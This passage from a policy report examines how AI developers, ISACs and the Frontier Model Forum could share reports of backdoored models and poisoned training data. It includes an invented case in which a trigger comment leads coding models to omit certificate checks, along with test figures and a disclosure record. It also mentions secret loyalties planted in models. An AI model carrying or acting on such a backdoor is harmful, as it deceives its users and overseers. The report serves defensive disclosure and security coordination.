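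TLP covers who may read a report. Many security teams write the content in STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), a format that software can read, and send it between organisations using a protocol called TAXII. The standards body OASIS publishes both. ELLIO's *STIX Data Model* describes the records of suspicious internet addresses that ELLIO, a threat-intelligence company, sends to subscribers. Each record includes a confidence rating, links to known actors and a TLP:AMBER marking. A subscriber's software can use these records without anyone retyping them.

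File hashes, web addresses and account names already fit into STIX, but OASIS's *STIX v2.1* has no standard object for an AI model, a training dataset or a trigger. The sender could describe these in ordinary text, which software cannot easily act on, or write an extension. OASIS requires every extension to have a formal definition, and warns that fields added by an older method may lose support. Companies would therefore need to agree on a definition before they could exchange backdoor reports automatically. Researchers have proposed an extension for AI models, but it is meant for models that detect threats. No widely adopted extension for backdoors appears to exist.

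A STIX indicator can have an expiry date, which makes sense for an internet address that an attacker has abandoned. But a developer may need the address of a poisoned page years later, when it investigates a model trained on an old copy of the page. Software that deletes expired indicators would delete that address.

### Catalogues of flaws and attacks

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a public list that gives each known security flaw an identifier, so that companies know they are discussing the same one. It is unclear whether a backdoored model can receive an identifier. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), general-purpose malicious code does not count as a vulnerability, but a product modified to contain a backdoor may. The organisations that assign identifiers must not decide solely on the basis that a product uses AI.

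Palo Alto Networks argues in *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* that the programme excludes backdoored models and poisoned datasets. That may be how the programme has worked so far, but its written rules are more flexible. The exception for modified products fits an open model that an attacker altered and uploaded again quite well. It is harder to apply to a model whose publisher built in the backdoor from the start, or to a dataset.

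Others in the industry would prefer to keep models off the CVE list. NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and software, says that in most cases the real flaw is in the software that loads and runs a model, with a possible exception when someone has deliberately backdoored a model through poisoned data. According to minutes of the CVE Board, which governs the programme, its AI working group similarly thinks that most problems arise in applications of AI models, not in the models themselves. CVE-2026-3071, which appears in HiddenLayer's *AI Security Advisory*, fits the list easily. Flair, a software library for language models, loaded model files unsafely, so a malicious file could run code on the user's computer. The library's developers can correct the loading function, whereas a backdoor in a model's weights has no faulty line of code to correct.

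Even a backdoor that qualified for a CVE identifier would be difficult to handle confidentially, because the CVE Program requires public disclosure of every flaw that receives one. Its rules also advise against identifiers for products that were never publicly available, so a developer that found a backdoor before release would normally not get one. The most appropriate assigning organisation, often the product's supplier, gets the first chance to decide, but the supplier of a malicious model may be the attacker. If the flaw is already public, the supplier cannot block the process by refusing or staying silent, because after 72 hours a higher-level organisation in the programme must decide whether a vulnerability exists.

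These rules may change. In July 2026 the CVE Program (2026) held a forum on using AI to find software flaws, but participants reached no clear consensus on broader changes. At the forum, Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat, a software company, described how hard it is to work out which products contain a vulnerable component, because names and identifiers are inconsistent. The same problem applies to backdoors, and fine-tuned models would make it worse because companies often fail to record where those models came from.

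MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) classifies types of mistake, such as failing to check an input, rather than individual cases. MITRE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology*, from April 2026, has four entries, which cover inputs altered to fool a recognition system, unchecked output from generative AI, unsafe handling of text that goes into prompts, and insecure settings for running a model. None covers poisoned training data or backdoored weights. MITRE acknowledges that separating attacks on AI from the weaknesses behind them is still difficult. Poisoning, for example, is an attack, and the weakness behind it might be that a developer trained on data without checking its source. For now, a report on a backdoor would have to use one of the general entries or leave the CWE field blank.

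*ATLAS* is a better fit because it classifies what attackers do. Its July 2026 version includes AML.T0020 for poisoning training data and AML.T0018 for manipulating a model, which has separate numbers for changing the weights, altering the architecture and hiding malware in the file. That month MITRE added AML.T0018.003, which covers changes to the template that assembles a model's prompts. Some model files contain this template, so an attacker can plant hidden instructions without changing the weights. Security companies already describe backdoors in *ATLAS* terms, as Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* does for open models.

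A technique number helps recipients sort reports and count similar attacks, but it does not identify the file to look for. AML.T0020 also covers poisoning that only degrades a model's performance, so the number alone does not show that a report concerns a backdoor. A report should also state which version of the numbering it follows, because the July 2026 version has no AML.T0019, which earlier versions used for publishing poisoned datasets.

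### An invented example

Everything in this example is invented, including the companies, the files and the figures. Alder and Birch both train coding models.

While checking Alder's training data, an engineer notices 340 files from a public code repository that contain the comment "build profile kestrel-9". After the comment, the code in each file opens a network connection without verifying the other computer's certificate, so an impostor could intercept the traffic. Two new accounts added all the files within three weeks.

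The files look suspicious, but Alder does not yet know whether they affected its model. It sends the model 400 coding requests that include the comment, the same 400 without it, and 400 with the similar comment "build profile kestrel-4". The model omits the certificate check in 248 answers (62%) with the real trigger, 8 (2%) without it and 12 (3%) with the similar comment. Alder needs figures like these because a single bad answer would prove very little. Cattell and Ghosh (2024) point out in a paper on disclosing flaws in machine-learning systems that a problem in a model must meet a statistical standard of validity.

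The test shows that the backdoor exists, but something in the training data other than the 340 files could have caused it. Alder trains two small models on the same code, one with the 340 files and one without. The model trained with the files omits the check in 44% of its answers to triggered requests, compared with 2% for the other model. This comparison, which nobody reported making in the DeepSeek R1 case, is good evidence that the files caused the backdoor. Alder then writes its record.

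| Field | Alder's entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier and version | ALDER-14, version 1 |
| Sharing label | TLP:AMBER+STRICT |
| Source | Repository address, identifiers of the 12 changes that added the files, and their dates |
| Hashes | One for each of the 340 files |
| Samples | Five complete files in an encrypted archive |
| Trigger | "build profile kestrel-9" in a code comment |
| Behaviour | The model writes network code without a certificate check |
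| Evidence | Results of both experiments, with the test prompts |
| Affected models | One released Alder model; other companies' models unknown |
| Attacker | Two account names; identity and intent unknown |
| Technique | AML.T0020, *ATLAS* version 2026.07 |
| CVE and CWE | None |
| Confidence | High that the files cause the behaviour, low about who wrote them or why |
| Advice | Search all stored data, including old copies; test models with at least 400 prompts |

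Alder considers TLP:RED, but that label would stop the recipient at another company from sharing the report with the data engineers needed to search for the files. TLP:AMBER would let recipients tell their clients, and Alder does not want the trigger to spread that far while its own model is still in use. It chooses TLP:AMBER+STRICT and plans to relax the label later. The hashes, address and account names go into ordinary STIX records. The trigger and test results go into an attached document, because the two companies have not agreed on a STIX extension for them.

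Birch first searches for the hashes and finds 290 of the files in its archive of downloaded code. It finds no matches in the cleaned data it used for training, because its software reformats every file. Searching for the comment and for similar code works better, and also finds 23 altered copies in a second repository that Alder did not know about.

Birch then repeats Alder's test. Its newest model omits the certificate check in 9 of 400 answers with the trigger and 8 of 400 without it, so there is no sign of a backdoor. Birch had removed most comments from that model's training data, which probably broke the link between the trigger and the insecure code. An older model, trained before Birch began removing comments, omits the check in 124 answers (31%) with the trigger and 8 (2%) without it.

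Some of Birch's clients still use the older model, but under the label, Birch may not tell them about the report. Birch immediately blocks prompts that contain the trigger, which also protects clients who know nothing about it. This fix is partial because a slightly different comment might also activate the backdoor. Birch asks Alder for permission to send its clients a short warning that omits the trigger, and Alder agrees. Birch also reports the second repository, which Alder adds to version 2 of the record.

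### When to publish the trigger

Someone who finds a flaw in ordinary software commonly tells the supplier first, allows time for a repair and then publishes. The same sequence works reasonably well for a model that customers reach over the internet. The developer can block the known trigger quickly, replace the model and then release the details. Replacing the model may take much longer than a normal software repair, because researchers have no certain way to remove a backdoor and the developer may have to retrain it.

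The attacker already knows the trigger, so keeping it secret mainly prevents other people from misusing it. This is a real danger, and MITRE lists searching published vulnerability research as an attack technique. The attacker would also learn from publication that somebody has found the backdoor, which may ruin an investigation or prompt a change of trigger. But if the finding stays secret, companies outside the sharing group that hold the same data or use the same model cannot protect themselves against the backdoor.

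Disclosure is harder for open models because the publisher cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. Waiting until everyone has replaced the model could delay the report indefinitely. It is probably better to name the affected model and describe the behaviour immediately, so that users can stop relying on it, but withhold the exact trigger for a fixed period. Withholding the trigger offers little protection if it is easy to find from the model's files.

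A company that finds a poisoned public dataset should warn others early, because more developers may download it every day. The company can publish the dataset's address without revealing the trigger, but anyone who still has access to the files may work out the trigger by reading them. The company should therefore ask the hosting site to remove the files before announcing where they are.

### What a recipient can check without the trigger

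A company that receives an address and hashes but no trigger can still check whether the files exist, when they appeared and whether it trained on them. It can also remove them from future training data without knowing exactly what they do. But it cannot repeat the main test on its finished model, so it has to rely on the sender's claim that the backdoor works. Complete samples would usually solve this problem, but they would also reveal the trigger.

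Recipients may give low priority to a backdoor report that leaves out the trigger. At the CVE Program's forum, Stig Palmquist, who works with open-source software maintainers, described how false and duplicate AI-generated reports add to their workload. He asked for short reports with just enough detail to reproduce the problem. A report without the trigger lacks that detail, even if the sender has good reasons for withholding it.

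The sender could offer to run the test on the recipient's model. However, if the recipient hosts the model, its logs will probably record the prompts, including the trigger. If the recipient hands over the model's weights instead, it gives a competitor its most valuable property. A third party that both companies trust could run the test and return only the result, much as the TrojAI evaluators did with detectors, but it would have to protect both the trigger and the model.

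The sender could instead share a hash of the trigger. The recipient could hash the phrases in its own training data and look for a match. It would discover the trigger if its data contained the poison, and would otherwise learn little. But this works only for exact strings, so a different space or capital letter would defeat it. Hashing also hides only triggers that are hard to guess, because anyone could hash every word in a dictionary and quickly identify a common one such as "deployment". The hash would at least let the sender prove later that it knew the trigger when it sent the warning, though not that the trigger worked.

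## The Frontier Model Forum: sharing among the largest developers

The Frontier Model Forum already runs a private channel through which six of the largest AI developers could send one another a report like Alder's. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the non-profit in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), which the Forum's executive director gave to a US House subcommittee in June, lists the same six members. As of September, the news on the Forum's *Publications* page showed no new members.

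Members fund the Forum through fees, and their representatives sit on the board that oversees it, according to the Forum's *Our mission* page. It is a 501(c)(6), the US tax category for trade associations, but it does not lobby. To join, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, have published guidelines for managing their risks, and commit to at least three years of financial support, according to the Forum's *Membership* page. The Forum defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. Developers somewhat behind the leaders can meet this definition, but a bank or an agency that fine-tunes a downloaded model would have little chance of qualifying for membership.

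### What the members agreed to share

The Forum first tried sharing findings that members were publishing anyway. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on malicious users, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies. Meanwhile, its staff spent about a year working out with the members' experts and lawyers what else competitors could tell one another. In March 2025, the Forum announced in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* that every member had signed a voluntary agreement. The Forum describes the agreement on its website but has not published the text.

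The agreement covers three categories of information:

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that may compromise a frontier model's safety, security or intended functionality, such as jailbreaks or data poisoning.
- **Threats** concern unauthorised access to a model or manipulation of it. Members may share information about possible attackers, their methods and the technical traces they leave.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop biological weapons or acting autonomously.

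A backdoor fits the first category even if the attacker did not use poisoned data, because it compromises what the model is meant to do. If an intruder edits the stored weights, the second category covers the intruder and the method of entry. The third category has little to do with backdoors. Members can send artifacts as well as descriptions. The Forum's February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, refers to "information and artifacts" related to data poisoning and other attacks. These could include samples of poisoned data, and perhaps test models with planted backdoors.

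The agreement could still exclude some backdoors, because it covers only problems unique to frontier AI and the Forum says it is meant for key risks to national security and public safety. A backdoor that makes a coding model sabotage power companies' software would clearly qualify, but one that makes a shopping assistant favour a particular brand probably would not, even if the attacker used the same technique for both. A backdoor in a small open model could also be excluded, unless the poisoned data that caused it threatened the members' own models.

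It is less clear whether the Forum's agreement covers secret loyalties. A model that secretly served a foreign government would be a national security risk, but the Forum does not mention such cases. If a senior executive planted the loyalty, reporting it would also mean telling competitors that one of the company's own leaders had compromised its model. The agreement is voluntary, so the company could choose not to report it.

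### What recipients may do with the information

Members may use the information they receive only for the nine purposes listed in the Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief on information sharing. The brief names data poisoning under "safeguards" but does not otherwise discuss backdoors, so this report applies the brief's categories to backdoors in the right-hand column below.

| Permitted use | What a company that received a backdoor report could do |
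|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Look for the attacker's accounts and web addresses |
| Safe development of models | Fine-tune on synthetic data to weaken the planted behaviour |
| Incident response | Prepare a plan for withdrawing a backdoored model |
| Model evaluations | Add the trigger to its regular tests |
| Safeguards | Improve the filters that remove poisoned data |
| Safety research | Study why the backdoor survives later training |
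| Safety guidance | Change internal rules about which data staff may use |
| Monitoring and detection | Watch for customers who enter the trigger |
| Vulnerability assessments | Search its own data and models, and repair what it finds |

These purposes cover everything Birch did in the invented example except warning its clients, since all nine concern work inside the recipient's own organisation or research. The agreement may deal with such warnings elsewhere. If it does not, a recipient would need the sender's permission, as Birch did, and getting it could take days while clients continued to use an affected model.

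The restrictions are also the main visible protection for intellectual property. Suppose a member reports that it found poison in code it bought from a named supplier. The other members may check whether they bought the same files, but may not use the report to find better training data for their next coding model. This rule would be difficult to enforce, because an engineer who has read the supplier's name cannot forget it, and the sender could not tell why a competitor later signed a contract with that supplier. A careful sender would leave out the name when a file hash is enough.

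The Forum says its legal and technical systems keep exchanges confidential and comply with antitrust law, which restricts coordination between competitors. Limiting the exchange to attacks, dangerous capabilities and defences presumably helps with compliance, since these topics give members no reason to discuss prices or release dates. The Forum has not said who at each company can read a report, whether the sender can choose the recipients, or what happens to a member that breaks the rules. In his testimony, Meserole asked the government for clear guidance on which security information companies may share under antitrust and export control law. His request suggests that the agreement has not removed all legal doubt.

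### What the Forum reports about its first year

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum said its members had successfully shared information under the agreement, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. In May, it added that shared information had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but it did not describe the improvements or say how many reports members had exchanged.

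None of these statements reports an exchange about data poisoning or backdoors. The closest is a sentence in the February update, which says that members have shared "the covered information above". That phrase could be read to include poisoning, which appears earlier in the update, but only in a list of things that members *may* share. No title on the Forum's publications page concerns poisoning or backdoors, although the page lists briefs on subjects such as agent security and biological risk.

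The Forum's silence about whether members have exchanged backdoor information is hard to interpret. If members had exchanged a trigger, the Forum would have good reason not to disclose it. The members may equally have had nothing to exchange, since confirmed cases are so rare. According to the public evidence, members have permission to share backdoor information and a working channel for sending it, but nobody outside the group can tell whether they have used the channel to do so.

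The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that grades AI companies on safety, reached a similar view of the agreement as a whole, judging from the Forum's 2025 announcement that details of implementation and use were unclear. The two updates in 2026 specified the permitted uses and gave some examples, but they are the Forum's own account of its success, and outsiders cannot check whether a warning ever reached another company in time to be useful.

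The Forum could publish more without helping attackers, such as the yearly number of reports in each category, the typical delay before other members received them, and the share that led a recipient to find a problem of its own. But the Forum has only six members, so if it published a separate figure for backdoors and there was only one, journalists and customers would try to guess which company was affected. A single figure for all vulnerabilities would avoid this, but it would not show whether any of them were backdoors.

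Members have agreed on common methods for other problems. For example, the Frontier Model Forum has released a framework for rating how serious it is when someone gets past a model's safeguards against cyber misuse. According to Sarah Heck of Anthropic, security experts from several member companies developed it. A similar scale for backdoors would help recipients decide which reports to examine first. It would have to use different criteria, such as how likely a customer is to enter the trigger by accident, how many other models learned from the same data, and whether the developer can still recall the affected model.

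### The distillation case

The most specific public account of companies using the Forum's information-sharing channel is about model copying, not backdoors. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (6 April 2026) reported that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect adversarial distillation by Chinese competitors. Bloomberg relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter.

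Distillation means training a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher" model. Developers often do this legitimately, for example to make a small version of their own model that runs on a phone. It becomes adversarial when an outsider does it covertly, usually in breach of the developer's terms of use. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes several techniques for collecting training data from the teacher, including asking it to solve difficult problems and write out its reasoning, to criticise and improve another model's reasoning, or to grade answers and explain its criteria in detail.

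Each technique also has innocent uses, so a single conversation rarely proves misuse. A customer who asks for thousands of worked solutions in mathematics may be copying the model or building a tutoring service. This is one reason for companies to share information. Each developer alone would see only a demanding customer, but if accounts with the same payment details or the same unusual prompts appear at three developers in one week, the innocent explanation becomes less likely. Bloomberg did not report which details the companies exchanged.

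The case shows that direct competitors will use the Forum against an active opponent. It also suggests that the agreement's scope is flexible, because the Forum does not list distillation among its examples of shareable information. The Forum argues that distillation is a safety problem because a copy can acquire the original model's abilities without its safeguards. Meserole told Congress that malicious actors could use openly released copies to attack critical infrastructure. The companies also have a commercial interest, since the copies compete with their products.

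That interest is one reason the case is weak evidence about backdoors. Reporting distillation does a company very little harm, because the company presents itself as the victim of a competitor. To report a backdoor, it would have to admit to its rivals that a product its customers may still be using has a defect. Its willingness to report distillation therefore does not show that it would report a backdoor.

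Backdoor reports also take more technical work to act on than reports of distillation. Distillation takes place through the developer's own service, which logs the accounts, payments and prompts involved, and other developers can search their logs for the same traces within hours. Developers who receive a backdoor report have to search old training data and repeatedly test their own models, often without finding anything.

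Political support made cooperation against distillation safer too. The Institute for Law & AI reports that in April 2026 the White House issued a memorandum warning of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by Chinese entities, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill on the theft of American AI models. The institute questions the common assumption that distillation is theft. Even with this support, Meserole told Congress in June that clearer legal guidance on distillation would be especially valuable. If Bloomberg's sources were right, the three companies had by then been sharing information for at least two months, so legal uncertainty had evidently not stopped them when all three thought they were losing something.

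Part of this experience would carry over to backdoors. Staff at the three companies now presumably know whom to contact and have a secure way to send information about an attacker. If a finder has the names of accounts that uploaded poisoned files, the same staff could pass them on through a similar channel. The trigger, the samples and the test results would need more careful handling, and the distillation case does not show that the members have practised this.

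### Whether the group should stay small

The Frontier Model Forum deliberately limited the agreement to its members. In its May brief, it argues that sharing depends on trust and quickly loses its value if participants fear penalties, lawsuits or losses to competitors. It also wants to connect teams that are building defences with each other. It thinks a broader group with a vague purpose would send people too much information of little use to them, while important warnings might not reach anyone responsible for acting on them.

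This argument has some force for backdoors. The six members train their own models on large collections of text and code, have staff who can search those collections, and have probably downloaded many of the same pages. Having so few members also limits the risk of a leak when a report contains a trigger. If each recipient had an independent 2% chance of leaking the trigger, the overall risk would be about 10% with five recipients and 64% with fifty. The real chance is unknown, but the risk grows with every organisation added.

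The Forum's narrow membership also makes it a suitable place for early warnings. The Forum thinks that near-misses and other worrying signs should be shared through voluntary channels rather than formal incident reports. One example of a near-miss is a developer catching a poisoned dataset before training on it. Because that developer has harmed nobody and has less to be embarrassed about, it may be more willing to warn others than one that has already released an affected model.

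But many of the organisations that need a warning are outside the group. xAI, which trains frontier models, is not a member, and the Future of Life Institute found no public evidence that it systematically shares information about incidents or model failures with other companies. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which publish models that other companies download and adapt, are not members either. If a member discovered a backdoor in one of their models, the other five members might have little use for the information, since they mostly build on their own models. The publisher, the website hosting the file and the companies running copies would need it, but they could not receive it under the current agreement. The member that found the backdoor could contact them directly, but a member that learned of it from someone else's report might not be free to do so.

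Governments are also missing from the agreement, although the Forum's founding mandate included sharing information with them. An intelligence agency may know who is trying to plant backdoors or recruit engineers, which no developer can learn from its own training data. Companies can talk to officials without the Forum's agreement. According to Meserole, many frontier developers already have their own voluntary channels with the US government, and he would rather strengthen existing channels than create new ones. Those channels let each company report its own findings, but they leave the government with six partial accounts unless someone combines them, and agencies in other countries may receive none.

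Companies outside the group may also see themselves at a competitive disadvantage. InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026) reports that Aidan Gomez, the head of the AI company Cohere, argued in September 2026 that the leading developers' calls for stricter safety could protect their lead by letting them set the rules for everyone else. Gomez was not responding to the sharing agreement, but a private warning system does give its members an advantage, because they can remove poisoned data months before a smaller competitor hears of it.

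The lack of a public record makes such suspicions harder to answer. When the four founders announced the organisation in Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, they promised a public library of solutions to support good practice across the industry. The Forum has since published many briefs and technical reports, but none lets a smaller developer check its training data for something a member has found.

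Members could share different parts of a backdoor report with groups of different sizes. They could keep the trigger and complete samples among themselves, and quickly give other developers, model hubs and the public the file hashes and the addresses of datasets that the hosts have already removed. Smaller developers could then at least search their data for matches.

#### Plans to widen it

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum said it would pilot voluntary sharing with organisations that are not members, "starting with other frontier AI companies". By May it was also exploring exchanges with government partners. As of September, the Forum had not announced any outside participant in its list of news. Even a successful pilot would at first leave out the firms that adapt open models, because it would start with large developers.

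The Forum also plans to host and distribute tools that are too sensitive to publish. Members might contribute backdoored models and detectors to a private collection, similar to TrojAI's secret test models. Meserole says the Forum has allocated more than $10 million to AI security research and evaluations, so it has some experience supporting such work. It would be a much larger step for the Forum to act as the trusted third party that tests one member's trigger on another's model. The Forum would need both access to the model and staff who could run the tests, and the companies being tested would be represented on the board supervising the work.

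Three Forum members, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, are planning another body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They hope to launch it without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, which again relied on unnamed sources. The body would write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, support outside testing of models before release, and accredit auditors, according to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*. Its planners have not decided who may join, but they expect Meta and many developers of open models to be outside the first round of assessments. One person who had worked with the Forum doubted that founding such organisations solves the problem, and thought that companies and politicians sometimes do it to answer public concern.

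The new body could expect developers to report certain findings about backdoors, which the Forum's voluntary agreement does not. Much would depend on whether it defined an incident to include a backdoor that a company found before anyone used it. If so, a company might have to report the same backdoor to two groups with different rules and members. The Forum has said it wants its sharing to work alongside incident-reporting schemes as they develop, but neither organisation has explained how a confidential report from one would reach the other.

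## Sector information-sharing centres and the proposal for one for AI

Most companies that use AI will never qualify for the Frontier Model Forum, but many already belong to an ISAC for their own industry. The US government began encouraging industries to set up these centres in 1998. *Information Sharing and Awareness*, from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes them as non-profits that the owners and operators of critical infrastructure formed to share information between government and industry. Critical infrastructure means the systems a country cannot do without, such as banking, energy and water. CISA is the part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) that helps to protect them.

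In July 2025 the White House proposed an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) for AI. It could send warnings about backdoors to many more organisations than the Forum can. By mid-November 2026 the centre had apparently not opened, and the government had not said publicly who would belong to it.

### How a centre handles a report

The Financial Services ISAC (FS-ISAC) serves banks and other financial firms, and the Information Technology ISAC (IT-ISAC) serves technology companies. Both charge members fees, which can be more dependable than public money. The centre for US state and local governments had support from DHS, but CIS's *'It's not over'* (2026) describes it as starting its "next chapters" after losing federal funding. A centre funded by fees has to keep its members satisfied, and companies that don't pay may miss most of its warnings.

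The details differ between centres, but a member usually submits its findings through a secure website, by email or through an automatic feed, often in the STIX format. The member also chooses a Traffic Light Protocol label and decides whether other members may see its name.

The centre's analysts then remove customer data, trade secrets and, if the sender wants to stay anonymous, anything that could identify the sender. Similarly, in one of CISA's own sharing programmes, analysts redact proprietary information before they work on the data with government and industry partners. The centre's analysts also compare the report with earlier reports and other sources, look for mistakes such as a harmless web address in a list of malicious ones, and may ask the sender questions. The comparison may show that two reports that look minor separately describe the same campaign.

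Finally, the centre sends its members an alert with advice on what to do and a label showing how widely they may share it. For example, *CISA Announces New ANCHOR-CI System for Public-Private Infrastructure Security Collaboration* (2026), a notice from WaterISAC, the centre for water utilities, is marked TLP:CLEAR, the least restrictive label. A warning about an attack in progress would normally carry a stricter one. Centres also exchange information through the National Council of ISACs, so a warning from a bank can reach a hospital.

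This process would work well for some parts of a backdoor report. Analysts can handle the address of a poisoned dataset or the hash of a model file much as they handle a malicious website. The trigger is harder to share because a centre with thousands of members is unlikely to keep it secret for long.

Checking reports would be a bigger problem. An analyst can often confirm within minutes that a website is distributing malware, but confirming a backdoor takes repeated testing, like Alder's in the invented example. Unless the model is open, the analyst also would not have its weights. A centre without its own AI specialists would probably have to forward the sender's evidence marked as unconfirmed.

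Anonymity also protects AI developers less well than banks. Removing a bank's name from a report of a phishing email hides the bank among several thousand others. If one of five AI developers reports a backdoor, each of the others knows that the sender is one of four companies, and a description of the model may reveal which one. Analysts could remove the description, but recipients may need it to work out whether they use a model from the same family.

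### How well the centres work

Most of the evidence comes from the people who run ISACs. On a panel at the RSAC 2026 security conference, representatives of three centres said they were still trying to persuade members to share more than members find comfortable, according to the trade news site Cybersecurity Dive (2026).

Denise Anderson, who heads Health-ISAC and chairs the National Council of ISACs, recalled that in FS-ISAC's early days financial institutions were reluctant to put their names to information, which discouraged others from sharing. The centre made it easier to contribute, and when members saw who was sharing, they shared more. Anonymity can make a nervous company's first report easier, but it also keeps other companies from seeing who reported, which might persuade them to share too. An AI centre could let developers report anonymously and add their names later, once customers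 are safe.

Contributions are likely to remain uneven in any centre, since members can usually read the alerts whether or not they send reports. Some of this is harmless, because a small bank with two security staff has little to report. Pam Lindemoen of the retail and hospitality centre (RH-ISAC) told the panel that large companies have something like a duty to help smaller ones. In an AI centre, however, a handful of developers would hold most of the evidence about poisoned training data. If only two of five developers searched for poisoned data and reported it, the centre would probably learn nothing about an attack on the other three.

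Lindemoen worried most that faster, automated sharing would fill the alerts with noise, and that members would then lose trust in their centres. She also thought that AI analysis could break the "chain of custody" of threat data, the record of where it came from and who has handled it. That record would be especially important for a backdoor, because a recipient deciding whether to withdraw a model needs to know whether the sender ran the trigger 400 times or an AI system inferred the backdoor from a few odd answers. Anderson was more optimistic about automation, and her centre is looking into using AI to send alerts faster and to collect public information for its daily reports.

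Anderson also described a success for FS-ISAC. In 2012, hackers linked to Iran attacked the websites of US banks and accidentally hit a small Midwestern bank with the same name as a large one. FS-ISAC members sent their own staff to help it restart. A bank with a backdoored model might need similar help from people who can test models, but few banks have such staff to lend.

These accounts cannot show how many alerts members act on or how many attacks the alerts prevent. IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* concedes that people regarded ISACs as ineffective "not too long ago", but takes the White House's wish for another ISAC as a sign that they have since proved their worth. That is weak evidence, because governments sometimes copy a familiar institution without checking how well it works.

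### The government's plan

*America's AI Action Plan*, the administration's AI strategy of July 2025, proposes a centre called the AI-ISAC to share "AI-security threat information and intelligence across U.S. critical infrastructure sectors". DHS would lead it, working with the National Cyber Director's office at the White House and with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of the Commerce Department.

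The proposed AI information-sharing centre (ISAC) would be the first for a technology rather than a sector, according to Cybersecurity Dive. AI is not among the 16 sectors that the US government designates as critical infrastructure. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit, wants the government to add it (Johnson, 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*). Its proposed AI sector would include the companies that develop and train models, and CISA would lead the government's work on their cybersecurity. Designation can bring free help with incidents and tailored threat intelligence. Matt Hayden, a former DHS official, told Johnson that choosing a lead agency would start a bureaucratic turf war.

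The last detailed news of the AI-ISAC dates from 3 February 2026, when Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, spoke at an industry event. He told reporters that the government was internally reviewing a draft memo on how to set up the centre, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. He called the memo "pre-decisional" and said it contained several options. He did not know when the centre would open. Officials were still deciding how to balance government and industry leadership, and they did not want to duplicate what private companies already had. Andersen hoped to get the centre right so that the industry would not feel the need to create "a separate, parallel group" later.

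Six months later, on 4 August, the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 technology organisations associated with NVIDIA, announced plans for such a centre, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* summarises the draft, which provides for confidential reports of AI security incidents and near-misses, prompt notice to affected organisations, and independent governance so that no single vendor can control the findings. SAFE would cover open and proprietary systems, and its reviews would examine models and their supply chains, including poisoned datasets. But NVIDIA presents SAFE mainly as a response to incidents involving AI agents, and in August the alliance was still inviting others to help write the guidelines.

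The government has also set up other bodies. In July it created a group, now known as the Gold Eagle clearinghouse, in which AI developers and providers of essential services share software vulnerabilities that AI systems have found. In October President Trump announced a task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", to coordinate the government's dealings with infrastructure operators, AI companies and civil society. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) noted that CISA had no visible role in it. When Geller published *As the White House touts its AI task force* in November, CISA was still absent from public discussion of the task force, and experts told him that the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without the agency.

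CISA's weak position is a bad sign for the AI-ISAC, because the official who explained the plan works for the agency and DHS would lead the centre. But CISA's absence does not prove that the administration has dropped the plan. On 12 November the task force discussed how to get infrastructure operators to report AI-powered attacks. It also discussed progress on national standards for developers to report incidents and share security information. *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, a Reuters report published by CNA, does not mention an AI-ISAC.

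Any new centre would also face legal uncertainty. CNAS (2026), a security think tank, says the administration's approach relies heavily on voluntary cooperation under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015). That law protects companies that share certain threat information, but Congress has set it to expire on 11 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

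In early 2025, DHS disbanded a council whose rules gave companies legal protection for frank discussions with officials. The replacement it introduced in June 2026 lacks that protection. Errol Weiss of Health-ISAC objected that legal risk keeps companies from discussing sensitive incidents, according to the organization's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*.

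#### The other AI-ISAC

A private organisation already uses the name AI-ISAC. It announced its launch on 22 October 2025 in *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (EIN Presswire, 2025). Its headquarters are with the International Association of Certified ISAOs, in the Center for Space Education at NASA's Kennedy Space Center in Florida. (An ISAO is an information-sharing organisation that need not serve a particular sector.) The centre says it will share intelligence about threats and defences across critical infrastructure and provide security monitoring around the clock.

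The private centre is separate from the one in the Action Plan, though its location and the two former DHS officials who spoke at its launch could suggest otherwise. More than three months after that launch, Andersen was still describing the government's centre as undecided. The private centre's announcement names no AI developer as a member and does not mention poisoned training data or backdoors. A company with a sensitive finding should therefore check which AI-ISAC it is dealing with and who would receive the report.

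### A centre for developers

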